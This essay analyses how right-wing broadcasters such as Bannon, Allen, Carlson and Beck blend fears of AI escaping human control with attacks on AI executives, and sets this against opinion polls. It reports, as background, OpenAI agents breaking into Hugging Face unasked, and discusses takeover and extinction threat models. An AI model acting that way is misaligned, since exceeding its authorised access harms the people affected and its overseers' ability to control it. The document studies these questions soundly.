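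Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* reports that Bannon told his audience AI had to be halted or slowed, and that it belonged under "the control of humans and not the four horsemen of the apocalypse". His horsemen are the chief executives of America's leading AI firms. Since they are also humans, Bannon must mean that control should pass to other people. Someone worried mainly about AI escaping human control would have contrasted humans with the machine. Yet he seems to want a halt as well as a change in who controls AI, even though AI that is never built would not need controlling.

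In his advice to journalists, Entman distinguished between including scattered contrary facts in a story and challenging the frame that organises it. The same distinction applies to this kind of broadcast. The claim that "nobody knows how to control superintelligence" could challenge the whole elite framing, because "nobody" includes the elite. But it becomes a scattered fact if the host goes back to explaining everything by greed and never discusses what the claim implies for other builders.

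On Glenn Beck's show, Tegmark again combined a warning about superintelligence with an attack on a builder's beliefs, this time those Altman expressed in "The Merge". Beck suggested a motive other than greed. The Blaze's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* quotes him as saying that Altman "believes he's creating God", and that many people in Silicon Valley want to meet the God they create. This motive is no more flattering than greed, but it fits better with fears of a machine nobody can control, because people do not usually expect to control a god.

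Tegmark also combines these two warnings outside conservative media. Speaking to the left-leaning news programme Democracy Now! in July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, he warned of both AI with goals of its own and company leaders who want to replace humans.

### Miller's talk

Miller's talk at the National Conservatism conference, an annual event in Washington that is influential on the American right, was titled "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything". About 1,200 people had registered, and the speakers included several members of the Trump administration. Miller described himself to the audience as a conservative, a patriot and a parent, and argued that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. The talk later led to a dispute among people concerned with AI safety.

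Miller sounds much like Yudkowsky on human survival. He warned of superintelligences that people "can't understand, predict, or control" and that end up exterminating humanity. He said that engineers can analyse and debug ordinary software, but that the best AI systems are networks with more than a trillion connections, whose strengths would take a person about 130,000 years to read aloud. He added that nobody has any idea how to align such systems with human interests.

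Miller compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, with experts disagreeing only about whether the revolver holds one round or five. With six chambers, that is a risk of between 17 and 83 per cent. The comparison leaves out experts who think there is no risk. It portrays the developers as reckless, since they would die too. Miller also cited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as having warned about extinction.

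When Miller discussed education, he stopped treating AI as uncontrollable and assumed it would do what its makers wanted. He said the companies would train "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values" into superintelligent tutors, which would give the industry "total educational and ideological control over future generations". A company could have that kind of control only if its tutors taught exactly what it wanted for decades. If nobody has any idea how to align them, the company could not count on them to teach transhumanism or anything else.

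In Miller's defence, he told the audience before discussing education that many people find extinction too speculative, so he would describe what happens if humanity survives and gets the industry's best case. His claims about tutors are therefore conditional on that outcome. Lawyers argue like this when they say that their client was not at the scene and that, if he was, he acted in self-defence. This is a good way to argue as long as the speaker keeps the two stories separate.

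Miller soon mixes the threat from the machines with the threat from their makers. When he discusses work, he compares superintelligences to immigrants who cross the country's "digital borders", multiply into the billions and refuse to assimilate. They sound like a population with interests of its own. But he also describes the AI companies collecting all the income and paying most of it to the government to fund a welfare state costing $20 trillion a year. He reasonably asks how long the companies would keep paying. This worry about power concentration assumes that billions of unassimilated superintelligences would hand over everything they earn to the companies.

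Miller again treats the machines as products when he discusses marriage, describing them as companions that anticipate their owners' every desire. On religion, he says a superintelligence may demand that people have no other gods. By the end of the talk he is no longer describing the best case, and says the only winner of an AI race would be the superintelligence, "stamping on a human face, forever".

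The obedient machine and the escaped one also lead to opposite conclusions about China, where the difference matters most in practice. If a superintelligence would obey whoever built it, an American patriot could reasonably want his own country to build it first. Miller rejects that argument, assuming on this question that nobody will control the machine. He says the two countries are racing off a cliff, not up a mountain, and that "An American-made ASI [artificial superintelligence] would ruin everything we value in America". He thinks Xi Jinping might be persuaded that a Chinese one would take power away from the Communist Party.

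He also doesn't say that a conservative or Christian company could build superintelligence safely, though his complaint about the tutors' values could easily encourage one to try. He is happy for people with the right values to build lesser systems. He advises Keeper, a start-up that uses AI to match men and women who want marriage and children. He told the audience that Keeper was "all about traditional family values", and that it used narrow AI and had no ambition to develop superintelligence. He wants a worldwide shutdown of work on superintelligence, backed by treaties and a campaign to shame anyone who tries to build it.

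He returned to the subject of enemies at the end, urging conservatives to ruin the industry's influence in Washington. Its lobbyists, he said, want the government to let "our political enemies" summon "the most dangerous demons the world has ever seen". If the demons are as dangerous as he says, it should not matter who summons them.

### Three test questions

Tegmark, Bannon and Miller are all angry at the same people, so their tone says little about which danger they have in mind. It helps to ask three questions of any such argument:

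1. Does the machine do anything its builders do not want?
2. Would the danger remain under decent builders?
3. Would the remedy stop a decent builder too?

An argument is about loss of control only if the machine does something its builders do not want. Otherwise, however frightening the machine sounds, the argument is about builders who want to dominate or replace people, or about the side effects of a product that works. Miller's survival argument is about loss of control, but his argument about tutors is not, because the tutors work as their builders intend.

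In the question about decent builders, "decent" has to mean honest and well-meaning, with the same technical knowledge as today's builders. If it also meant "clever enough to have solved alignment", the danger of escape would disappear by definition. An honest company would not set out to indoctrinate other people's children, so Miller's complaint about the tutors would largely go away, but the company could still lose control of its machine.

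These two questions can have different answers. In Miller's account of work, the machines do what their builders want them to do, which is every job that anyone can do. Decent builders who sold the same machines would put just as many people out of work. That harm requires neither an escape nor a villain, so neither column of the table describes it well.

It helps to ask what remedy people want, because they are often clearer about that than about their reasons. Sending one executive to prison would stop only that executive. The statement promoted on *War Room* would stop even a well-intentioned developer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, it demands both a scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bannon makes both kinds of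 demand. Stopping AI would stop everyone, while taking it from the four horsemen would still let others develop it.

A proposed remedy alone can mislead about whether a speaker blames the machine or its maker. Someone may want a ban on superintelligence only to protect jobs or marriages, without believing that it could escape. Someone who does fear an escape may target the most careless company first because that is the one a court can reach. The remedy also does not match the diagnosis in Hedges's interview. Hedges names the capitalists as the greatest risk, but Lepore proposes that no technology corporation should run AI without public oversight, which would bind decent corporations too.

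Miller's shutdown would stop decent builders too, but his complaint about the tutors is no reason to stop them. If the tutors' values were the whole problem, new management could fix it. He has to argue that nobody can control the machine, or at least that it will take every job, to explain why his own side should not build it either.

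## What populist broadcasters say about machines escaping control

Steve Bannon was warning his listeners about transhumanists in February 2021, twenty-one months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His show was then called *War Room: Pandemic*, and he worried mostly about technology that goes inside the body. Media Matters' *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory* (2021) has clips from four episodes he broadcast between 18 and 26 February. Media Matters is a liberal group that monitors conservative media and is openly contemptuous of him, but the clips let people hear his own words.

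In those episodes Bannon called transhumanism "a religion of the technocratic elite". He said its followers were atheists and materialists who wanted eternal life, and that ordinary Trump supporters were unknowingly helping to pay for it. He expected it to end as communism had, as a "God that failed". He also promised to show how it all connected to the coronavirus, which he said came out of experiments in a Wuhan laboratory. Media Matters feared that talk of transhumanism would make his audience more suspicious of the new vaccines, but the link with vaccines is mostly its own inference, since the passages it quotes are about the virus.

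Andrew Torba, a guest who ran the social network Gab, told the audience that Silicon Valley's elites thought themselves "a superior race" and wanted to put chips in people's brains and wrists. He warned that the owners of the chips would also control the thoughts of anyone who had one implanted. Two days later, he and Bannon urged listeners to leave the existing system for a "Christian-centric economy".

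The trouble with Torba's chips is that they do exactly what their makers want. If decent people ran the same factory, nobody would become what he called a digital serf. Torba fears concentrated power and does not suggest that a machine might escape control. A separate Christian economy is a sensible answer to that fear only if the character of the people in charge is what matters.

Bannon also told listeners to read Harari's *Homo Deus*, which he called "absolutely brilliant". Harari describes how technology might defeat sickness and death, but he is careful not to predict that it will. Bannon was less careful, telling listeners that "these experiments are going on today". He credited the technologists with far more success than Harari did, and someone who thinks an elite is that capable has little reason to expect it to lose control of its machines.

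### *Dark Aeon* and the attacks on Musk

Joe Allen was attacking Musk on the show well before Bannon and Musk fell out in public. In two broadcasts, probably from early 2022, he presented Musk as a "Trojan Tesla" with an army of robots hiding inside, according to Salvo's *Resist the Technocracy!*. Salvo, a Christian magazine that Allen wrote for, lists the things Musk envisions, including a god-like AI that will threaten humanity and a brain chip that will protect people from it. Because the AI is listed between robot slaves and an escape to Mars, a reader could easily think Musk wanted it, although he had been warning about it for years.

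Allen also argued that Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual Davos meeting, saw Covid-19 as an opportunity to speed up the joining of the physical, digital and biological worlds. Schwab organises conferences and does not build AI, so a plot that includes him cannot be mainly about what a machine might do by itself.

Allen's book, *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, came out in 2023. In the subtitle, he blames transhumanism, and therefore the people who believe in it. The pandemic was still part of his account in August 2025, when he talked to the journalist Robert Wright. The topic list that Wright (2025) published includes Schwab and about thirteen minutes on how the pandemic "sparked a MAGA tech backlash". That backlash is a plausible reason the audience was ready for Allen, since people who had spent two years distrusting health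 officials and social media companies would not need much persuading to distrust AI companies.

Jonathan Pageau, an icon carver with a popular video channel, hosted Allen in April 2025 for a conversation titled *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* (Pageau, 2025). He introduced it by asking what happens when "our tools stop serving us and begin to define us". A tool that no longer serves anybody has, in a sense, escaped control, but a phone can define its owner while working perfectly. The other themes Pageau lists, such as ego and the seductions of power, are human failings.

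By then Bannon's quarrel with Musk was public, and it had little to do with AI. He had called Musk "evil" by the time Inskeep interviewed him in January 2025, but they were fighting over H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreigners. Bannon later called on Trump to nationalise SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. He would probably dislike Musk even if he thought Musk's machines were safe. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) suggests that AI may be just another part of the two men's struggle for influence. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because *War Room* was attacking transhumanists in 2021 and Musk by about 2022, before Musk had much influence with Trump.

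### Bannon's demon

In June 2025 Salon quoted Bannon calling AI "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history". He said that "the most irresponsible people" were in charge of it, and named Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He said that they wanted eternal life because they did not believe in the principles of the Judeo-Christian West, that they also wanted money and power, and that "it must be stopped".

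The charge about eternal life had not changed since 2021. The charge of irresponsibility is more relevant to machines escaping control, because it suggests that a machine could do harm its builders did not intend. Bannon did not say in that passage what the harm would be, and the motives he listed could equally belong to men whose machines obeyed them.

Allen told Salon he did not think Bannon meant the four horsemen literally, but he thought Bannon was much more literal when he called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit. A believer who considers building a superintelligence blasphemous has reason enough to oppose it, even if the machine always obeys and its builders are kind and careful. Bannon can therefore want everyone to stop without having a view on whether machines can escape control.

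Tegmark, appearing as a guest on 22 October 2025, told the audience that nobody knows how to control superintelligence. On 6 November, Bannon said of AI's builders, "These people are out of control," in a clip from Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as “boy geniuses”* (2025). He said he would not trust them to do anything and considered them totally incompetent outside "a very narrow area of tech." Because he exempted that area, his criticism gives little reason to expect machines to escape control. His immediate worry was the economy, which he said the country had bet on these people.

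Bannon came closer to describing loss of control in *Silicon Rebellion*, a Blaze Media interview from a few days after the conservative conference AmFest 2025. He called AI "the central issue of our time" and warned, "We are summoning the demon in a very primal way." The phrase comes from a 2014 interview with Musk. In stories about demons, the magician usually thinks he can control what he has summoned and finds out that he can't, so the image suits a machine that turns on its builders. By saying "we", Bannon also spreads the blame more widely than he usually does.

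But in the interview, the fundamental question for Bannon is a different one: "Who controls the country? Who decides what direction we go?" He said the tech bros "run the deal" now, and asked whether they or the American people would run it in future. The answer would make no difference to how a machine beyond human control behaved.

The two remarks are consistent if Bannon is thinking of the decision to build the machine. Who governs the country matters a great deal before the machine exists, because the government can still refuse to let anyone build it. On this reading, he wants the American people in charge so that they can refuse. But someone worried about escape would also have to object if the American public, or a president it likes, chose to build it.

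The interviewer may have influenced the emphasis. He co-founded an AI company, favours AI that anybody can run and modify, and argues that every fight over AI is really about whether a few people or many will hold power. He also doubts some of Bannon's charges. Bannon tells reporters that AI is draining the aquifers, but the interviewer cites estimates that American data centres use about 0.2 per cent of the nation's fresh water, and that AI accounts for only part of that. He thinks people on both left and right raise such complaints mainly to weaken the billionaires' power. That is hard to prove, but it would explain why Bannon keeps blaming much the same people for new harms.

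### Joe Allen's sentient computers

Allen talks more readily than Bannon about machines that act for themselves. In the Nashville talk he discussed what might become of people once AI had spread through the solar system. "Better to reconfigure our atoms into robot components," he said, than to let people use up resources as pets. Yudkowsky has long made a similar point, that an AI could use people's atoms for something else, but in his version this happens because the builders failed to give the AI the right goals. The Blaze includes Allen's remark in an account of what the builders want, which makes the same outcome part of their plan.

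Allen's comparison of AI to communism works against this. As The Blaze retells it, communism was an insane vision that seemed impossible until people believed in it and acted on it, and it then killed tens of millions without producing the utopia. If AI is like that, its builders will not get what they planned either. Bannon's "God that failed" implies the same. A speaker who followed this reasoning through would be describing something close to loss of control, with the transhumanists among the victims of their own project.

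*War Room* discussed a specific AI model in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos. According to StationLM's *Episode 5284*, a summary of one broadcast, Allen talked about autonomous hacking and how regulation might deal with it. A system that hacks autonomously needs no human guidance, but it might still hack only when its owner tells it to. The ability would make an escaped machine more dangerous, but it does not show that a machine is likely to escape.

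Allen plainly described machines escaping control in his interview with Weiss, which came out on 10 July 2026. He imagined people living under a class of sentient computers that watch and control their every move, with no builder in charge. The attack on Hugging Face began the next day, so he was not reacting to it. But he was musing over a carafe of wine, and this was one of several futures he tried out on her. In another, which he did not expect to happen, a politician takes a longevity injection, lives for ever, turns against technology and shuts down the economy, after which China takes over.

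He also told Weiss he was "proudly" in the tradition of the Satanic Panic, the 1980s American scare in which people accused day-care workers and others of abusing children in secret rituals. Investigators never found the satanic networks, and innocent people went to prison. Allen may have been teasing her, but the comparison is an odd one for someone who wants people to believe his own accusations.

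Allen's guests include people who think the machine itself is the danger. Besides Tegmark, there is Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, whose *Living with a 50% P(Doom)* gives his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe in its title. Allen has also aired Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. It is hard to say whether he agrees with them, because he doesn't discuss alignment in any of these passages. His own fear depends less on alignment than theirs does, because he fears a world in which machines do every job better and people become obsolete, which could happen even if every machine obeyed.

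### Bannon after the Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, people who feared machines escaping control had plenty to talk about. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a string of employees had resigned from the big AI companies over safety. On 15 September, Bannon spoke at a Future of Life Institute conference in Washington, back to back with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

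The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* mentions the break-in as background, but the remarks it quotes from Bannon are about the people in charge. "We can never trust what an oligarch says," he told the audience, adding that the AI companies had no viable business plan and would expect the public to bail them out while they kept the profits. In a statement quoted in The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie*, he said that oligarchs had "lied from the beginning about the dangers of acceleration with zero guardrails" and had endangered the nation and mankind.

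The phrase "from the beginning" is unfair to some of the people who built AI, because they said it was dangerous before they built it. Musk warned about it publicly in 2014, and Bannon took his image of a demon from that warning. In 2017, Altman wrote about humanity fading away. Building AI after giving such warnings is arguably worse than lying about the danger, and it is certainly easier to prove.

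Bannon also faces the difficulty that if people can never trust an oligarch, they have no reason to believe the oligarchs who now admit that AI is dangerous. He could reply that an admission is more believable than a boast because it goes against the speaker's interests. But the economist Daron Acemoglu, who was at the same conference, had told Salon the year before that many of the industry's warnings are effectively marketing, since talk of superintelligence helps companies raise money. Bannon would do better to cite the break-in itself, because the evidence for it includes an investigation by outsiders, and nobody has to take an executive's word that the agents disobeyed.

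*AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that both speakers warned of potentially catastrophic risks, and quotes Bannon on "the bottomless pit abyss of the downside". The phrase is as bleak as anything he said in 2025, but it leaves open whether the danger is that the machine disobeys or that it obeys the wrong men.

Bannon's argument seems to have changed very little. He blamed the same people as the year before, with the same contempt, but he also took Amodei and Altman's recent calls for a slower pace as an admission of guilt. He made these remarks to a conference and the press, though, and may have told his own listeners more about the agents.

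### Carlson's interview with Altman

Tucker Carlson himself raised the idea that AI might have a will of its own when he interviewed Altman for the episode of 10 September 2025. The transcript from The Singju Post (2025) begins with Carlson saying that ChatGPT and similar systems make independent judgments and produce results "that were not programmed in". He asked whether they were alive. Altman said they were not, and that they had no sense of agency or autonomy. "They don't do anything unless you ask," he said. Ten months later, his company's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to.

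Carlson then said that somebody involved in developing the technology had told him it lies. Altman preferred to say that it hallucinates, and gave an example. If asked what year President Tucker Carlson was born, an early version of ChatGPT would guess a year instead of correctly answering that there had been no such president. People who ask such questions usually have their facts right, so the patterns in its training data made a year the most likely continuation. Altman thought OpenAI had mostly trained this fault out.

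Whether a system is lying or guessing badly matters to the question of escape, because a lie implies some aim that the truth would get in the way of, not just a defect. Carlson objected that even the guess looked like "an act of will". Altman answered that a big computer was multiplying large numbers very quickly, but admitted that it felt like more than a fancy calculator to use.

Carlson then turned from the machine's autonomy to religion, without asking whether OpenAI could stop a system that had a will. He said people concluded that the machine had "a kind of autonomy or a spirit within it", and that some worshipped it. He asked Altman whether he had ever felt anything divine in it, and then whether he believed in God.

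Carlson said the technology was on course to "have more power than people" and concluded that Altman would have "more power than any living person". That follows only if the technology does what Altman tells it, but Altman did not raise this objection. He said he used to worry a lot about AI concentrating power in a few hands, but now expected it to make billions of people more capable. The two men disagreed about who would benefit from the technology's power, but both assumed it would obey.

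Carlson then asked what moral framework OpenAI had put into ChatGPT, if it is only a machine and the product of its inputs. Altman said the system first learns from an enormous range of human writing, good and bad. OpenAI then has to "align it to behave one way or another", and it publishes the rules it wants the system to follow in a document called the Model Spec. Carlson pointed out that human writing includes both the Marquis de Sade and the Gospel of John, and asked what criteria the company used to choose between them. Altman said it had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers and then made some decisions.

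Carlson asked Altman to name the people who made these decisions. Altman would not identify his staff but said people should hold him accountable, since he or the board could overrule any staff member. Carlson replied that in that case the assumptions Altman had grown up with would spread to billions of people. Altman said he did not want to impose his own views, and that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's. Carlson objected that humanity's preferences are far from the average Middle American's, and asked whether Altman would accept an AI that shared most Africans' opposition to gay marriage. Altman said users should be free to hold such views, but this did not settle what ChatGPT should say by default.

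Carlson's question to Altman is reasonable, and engineers cannot answer it for him. Even a system that followed its rules perfectly would be following rules that somebody chose, and Carlson wants to know who. But his complaint would mostly disappear if the builder shared his morals. It also assumes that the system follows its rules. Altman had said that publishing the rules lets people tell whether bad behaviour is "a bug" or intended, and Carlson was interested in what OpenAI intended.

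The same thing happened when Carlson brought up a lawsuit over a suicide that ChatGPT had appeared to facilitate. He first asked how it had happened, a question about a machine doing something its builder presumably did not want. Altman called it a tragedy. Carlson then asked what ChatGPT's "official position" on suicide was, and pressed him on countries where assisted dying is legal. Altman conceded that the system might present it as an option to terminally ill people in such a country. Carlson questioned OpenAI's values skilfully. But if the allegation is true, ChatGPT did harm while its official position was that suicide is bad, and a better official position would not by itself have prevented that.

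### Glenn Beck, Alex Jones and Wynton Hall

Tegmark gave the warning about superintelligence on Glenn Beck's show, as he had on *War Room*. Beck added the claim that Altman believes he is creating God. This puts the focus on the builder's vanity, although a more modest builder could produce a machine that is just as hard to control.

The media company Beck founded publishes a wider range of opinion than that, though its articles don't establish what Beck himself believes. Its account of Allen's talk presents AI as something its builders intend to replace humanity. *Silicon Rebellion* lists several disputes over AI, including whether a superintelligence would be a god that grants eternal life or an evil one that "will destroy us all", but it treats the question of who holds power as what connects them all.

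The evidence about Alex Jones's views is second-hand. Allen told Salon that Jones, on the fringe of the right, takes the idea of the singularity "entirely too seriously", while more conventional conservatives don't know or care about the technology. Salon defines the singularity as the hypothetical point at which AI can improve itself, leading to an uncontrollable cascade of advances. It traces current discussion of the idea to a 1993 paper by the mathematician Vernor Vinge, who expected humans to create something more intelligent than themselves by about 2030.

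Someone who takes this seriously might well believe that machines could escape. He might also believe that a hidden elite will steer the process, because progress too fast for the public to follow can still suit the people who own the computers. It is unclear from Allen's remark which of these Jones believes, and the remark is a put-down from a man working for a rival show.

Wynton Hall's views on escape would have to come from his book, *Code Red*, which the table does not draw on. The table also leaves out Jones's own broadcasts. It uses selected passages, not every episode, so any of these people may have said more about escape on other days. Only Bannon's row includes evidence from after the Hugging Face break-in.

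| Broadcaster | Version of the elite framing | Is escape kept? | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon, early | Atheist technocrats seek eternal life, and a guest adds that they will rule people through chips | No | February 2021 |
| Steve Bannon, recent | Irresponsible oligarchs summon a demon, run the country and lie about the danger | Partly: the demon suggests it, but he mostly asks who is in charge | June 2025 to September 2026 |
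| Joe Allen | Builders plan to merge humans with machines or replace them | Yes, though sometimes as the builders' plan | Undated Nashville talk; July 2026 |
| Tucker Carlson | Unaccountable builders spread their own morals through the machine | Raised by Carlson himself, who then turns to Altman's values | September 2025 |
| Glenn Beck | Altman believes he is creating God | Yes, but a guest supplies it | Undated |
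| Alex Jones | Not examined | Unclear: Allen says he takes the singularity too seriously | June 2025, second-hand |
| Wynton Hall | Not examined | Not examined | None |

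## What listeners and voters take from it

Bannon and Carlson often shift from warning about AI to blaming the people who own it, but their listeners may not make the same shift. Someone who hears that the builders are wicked might stop worrying about losing control of AI, since people who mean to rule through it presumably have it under control. Or she might worry more, because she no longer believes the builders when they tell her it is safe.

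### Fear of the machine and distrust of its makers

In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 52 per cent of American adults surveyed were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming it.

CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. The 52 per cent who chose "humans" may support the elite framing only in part, because the word covers a fraudster with a voice program as well as a chief executive. Some of them may fear criminals and have no quarrel with OpenAI. The forced choice also hides people who fear both humans and AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that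 people would use it to harm others.

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Those figures add up to 147 per cent, so at least 47 per cent must hold both views. For about half the public, distrust of the people building AI has not replaced fear of AI. The survival question left open whether the AI would be acting alone, though, so some of these people may have been picturing a dictator using AI that follows orders.

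A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October 2026 came closer to asking about loss of control. In it, 62 per cent said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The share was about the same in August 2025, although the Hugging Face break-in, a string of resignations and a good deal of commentary from Bannon came between the two polls. The lack of change is hard to interpret, because news of disobedient AI agents could have raised the share while talk of oligarchs lowered it. But it gives no sign that blaming oligarchs has displaced much of the fear of AI.

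In the same poll, voters could name more than one threat to American workers, and 84 per cent named AI, compared with 73 per cent for large corporations and 60 per cent for illegal immigration.

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Bannon wants human control too, but by people other than the chief executives. The poll question is too vague to separate people who fear AI escaping human control from people who fear Sam Altman, because both would give the same answer.

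Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the article, mainly fears losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the *Terminator* films and said of AI, "It's going to evolve," but his account has no villain.

### Republicans and Democrats

Republicans are less worried about AI than Democrats, the opposite of what we would expect if broadcasters on the right had alarmed their own side. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives results by party from an October poll of adults by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos on the possible consequences of AI's growth. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of human extinction, and much more likely to see a high risk of greater economic inequality. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) summarises an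 Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, which shows a similar gap in the share calling AI's risks very serious.

Republicans also trust the companies slightly more, though hardly anyone trusts them much. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports these figures from a survey of 2,257 likely voters that Tavern Research ran for Demand Progress. Demand Progress was campaigning against a ban on state AI laws at the time, so it had a reason to want this result.

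| Opinion | Date | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of human extinction | October 2026 | 40% | 34% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk of more economic inequality | October 2026 | 66% | 57% | 36% | The Pulse of NH |
| AI risks are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 45% | 29% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | October 2026 | About 75% | Not given | About 50% | Los Angeles Times |
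| Support stricter government regulation | October 2026 | 80% | Not given | 61% | CNA |
| Trust companies to put enough priority on safety (advocate's poll) | December 2025 | 8% | 9% | 18% | Common Dreams |
| Big technology companies have too much influence over AI policy (advocate's poll) | December 2025 | 81% | 81% | 74% | Common Dreams |

The gap may not have existed three years earlier. In July 2023, about three in four Democrats and Republicans alike thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which is also an advocacy group and favours a cautious approach to AI. But people need to be much less worried to agree that something "could eventually" happen than to call it a high risk now, so the two polls do not show that the parties have drifted apart.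 If they have, they did so while *War Room* was attacking AI almost daily.

Trump is a likely reason. He has called the warnings about AI a hoax and opposes slowing its development, so a Republican who listens to Bannon gets conflicting messages from him and the president they both support.

The broadcasters' audiences are also too small to change these totals noticeably. In the Pew survey, 9 per cent of Republicans regularly got news from Carlson's network. If he increased the share of those Republicans who held a particular worry by 20 points, the share among all Republicans would rise by less than 2 points, which an ordinary poll could not detect. The party figures therefore do not show that the broadcasters have failed to persuade their own listeners.

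### How many want to slow down or stop

Most Americans want AI companies to go more slowly, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September 2026. In it, 55 per cent said slowing down would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad, with the rest unsure or not answering. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent said development was too fast. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that about 8 in 10 of the 1,001 registered voters in a December 2025 poll preferred a careful approach to rapid advancement, though it is easy to agree with an approach described as "careful".

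Support for stopping AI development varies even more between polls. Quinnipiac found that 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely. The results are compatible because Quinnipiac asked about a temporary stop that applied only to powerful systems.

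Quinnipiac's question about standards is more useful here than a question about slowing down, because wanting to slow AI development does not show whom or what a person blames. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Well-meaning companies would have to meet the standards too, so most of the people who distrust today's developers are also willing to restrict better ones.

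When Fox's pollsters asked who should oversee AI, the most popular answer was the tech industry, at 28 per cent, followed by state governments at 26, Congress at 24 and the president at 11. Broadcasters who want to take AI away from the companies could point out that 28 per cent is a small minority, but the public has not agreed on who should oversee it instead.

### What people write without prompting

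In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe their own fears and hopes about AI, rather than giving them a list of worries to agree or disagree with, as pollsters do. They recruited 330 Americans through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and matched them to the population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. They compared the answers with views extracted from *Time* magazine's interviews with the 100 people on its 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI.

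Participants wrote most often about lost jobs, with 144 mentions, followed by better social services such as medicine (74), irresponsible use of AI (66), higher productivity (65) and misinformation (55). Uncontrollable AI was not one of the five leading themes, although 15 of the most fearful white participants mentioned it. The researchers nevertheless sum up the difference by saying that the public fears AI getting out of control while the influencers emphasise regulation. Concern about the powerful appeared as part of irresponsible use, where people mentioned exploitation by corporations and governments alongside crime and surveillance.

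Among the influencers, jobs also came first (13 mentions), then privacy (12) and irresponsible use (11). Their calls for oversight, including a global body to govern AI, fell under irresponsible use. They also worried about arms races and shifts in power between countries.

Participants then chose between pairs of items from a list of 20 fears and 20 hopes taken from the influencers. A worry that few people volunteer can rank high in this kind of exercise. Participants had also just read the views of at least five influencers, which may have affected their choices. Billionaires and people working in Silicon Valley were among the influencers whose priorities least matched the public's, while academics and influencers under 38 were a closer match. That result suits Bannon's argument, but the study measured whether the groups had the same priorities, not whether the public thought the billionaires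 were dangerous.

### Data centres in the midterms

AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to exit-poll interviews with thousands of people reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one built in their own community. Most of those opponents voted for Democrats.

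Voters could call several things a major factor, so "over half" is less impressive than it sounds. CBS News (2026), in its overview of the same exit poll, reports that roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, they chose the economy most often.

The exit poll also does not show whether voters opposed data centres because they feared AI, were angry at the people building it, or disliked the noise. Those who thought AI did more harm than good were the ones who opposed data centres, but "harm" could mean anything from lost jobs to extinction.

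Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives the researchers' own account of a survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026. Sixty-five per cent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, which the researchers counted as one reason. The respondent they quote as an example wanted AI to be "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, a worry at least as much about the technology as about the people selling it.

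### Testing the message itself

Hearing an argument about AI can change people's minds. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and took questions from Greg Kestin, a physicist there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the talk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, it rose by 12 percentage points, and none of them lowered their estimate. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

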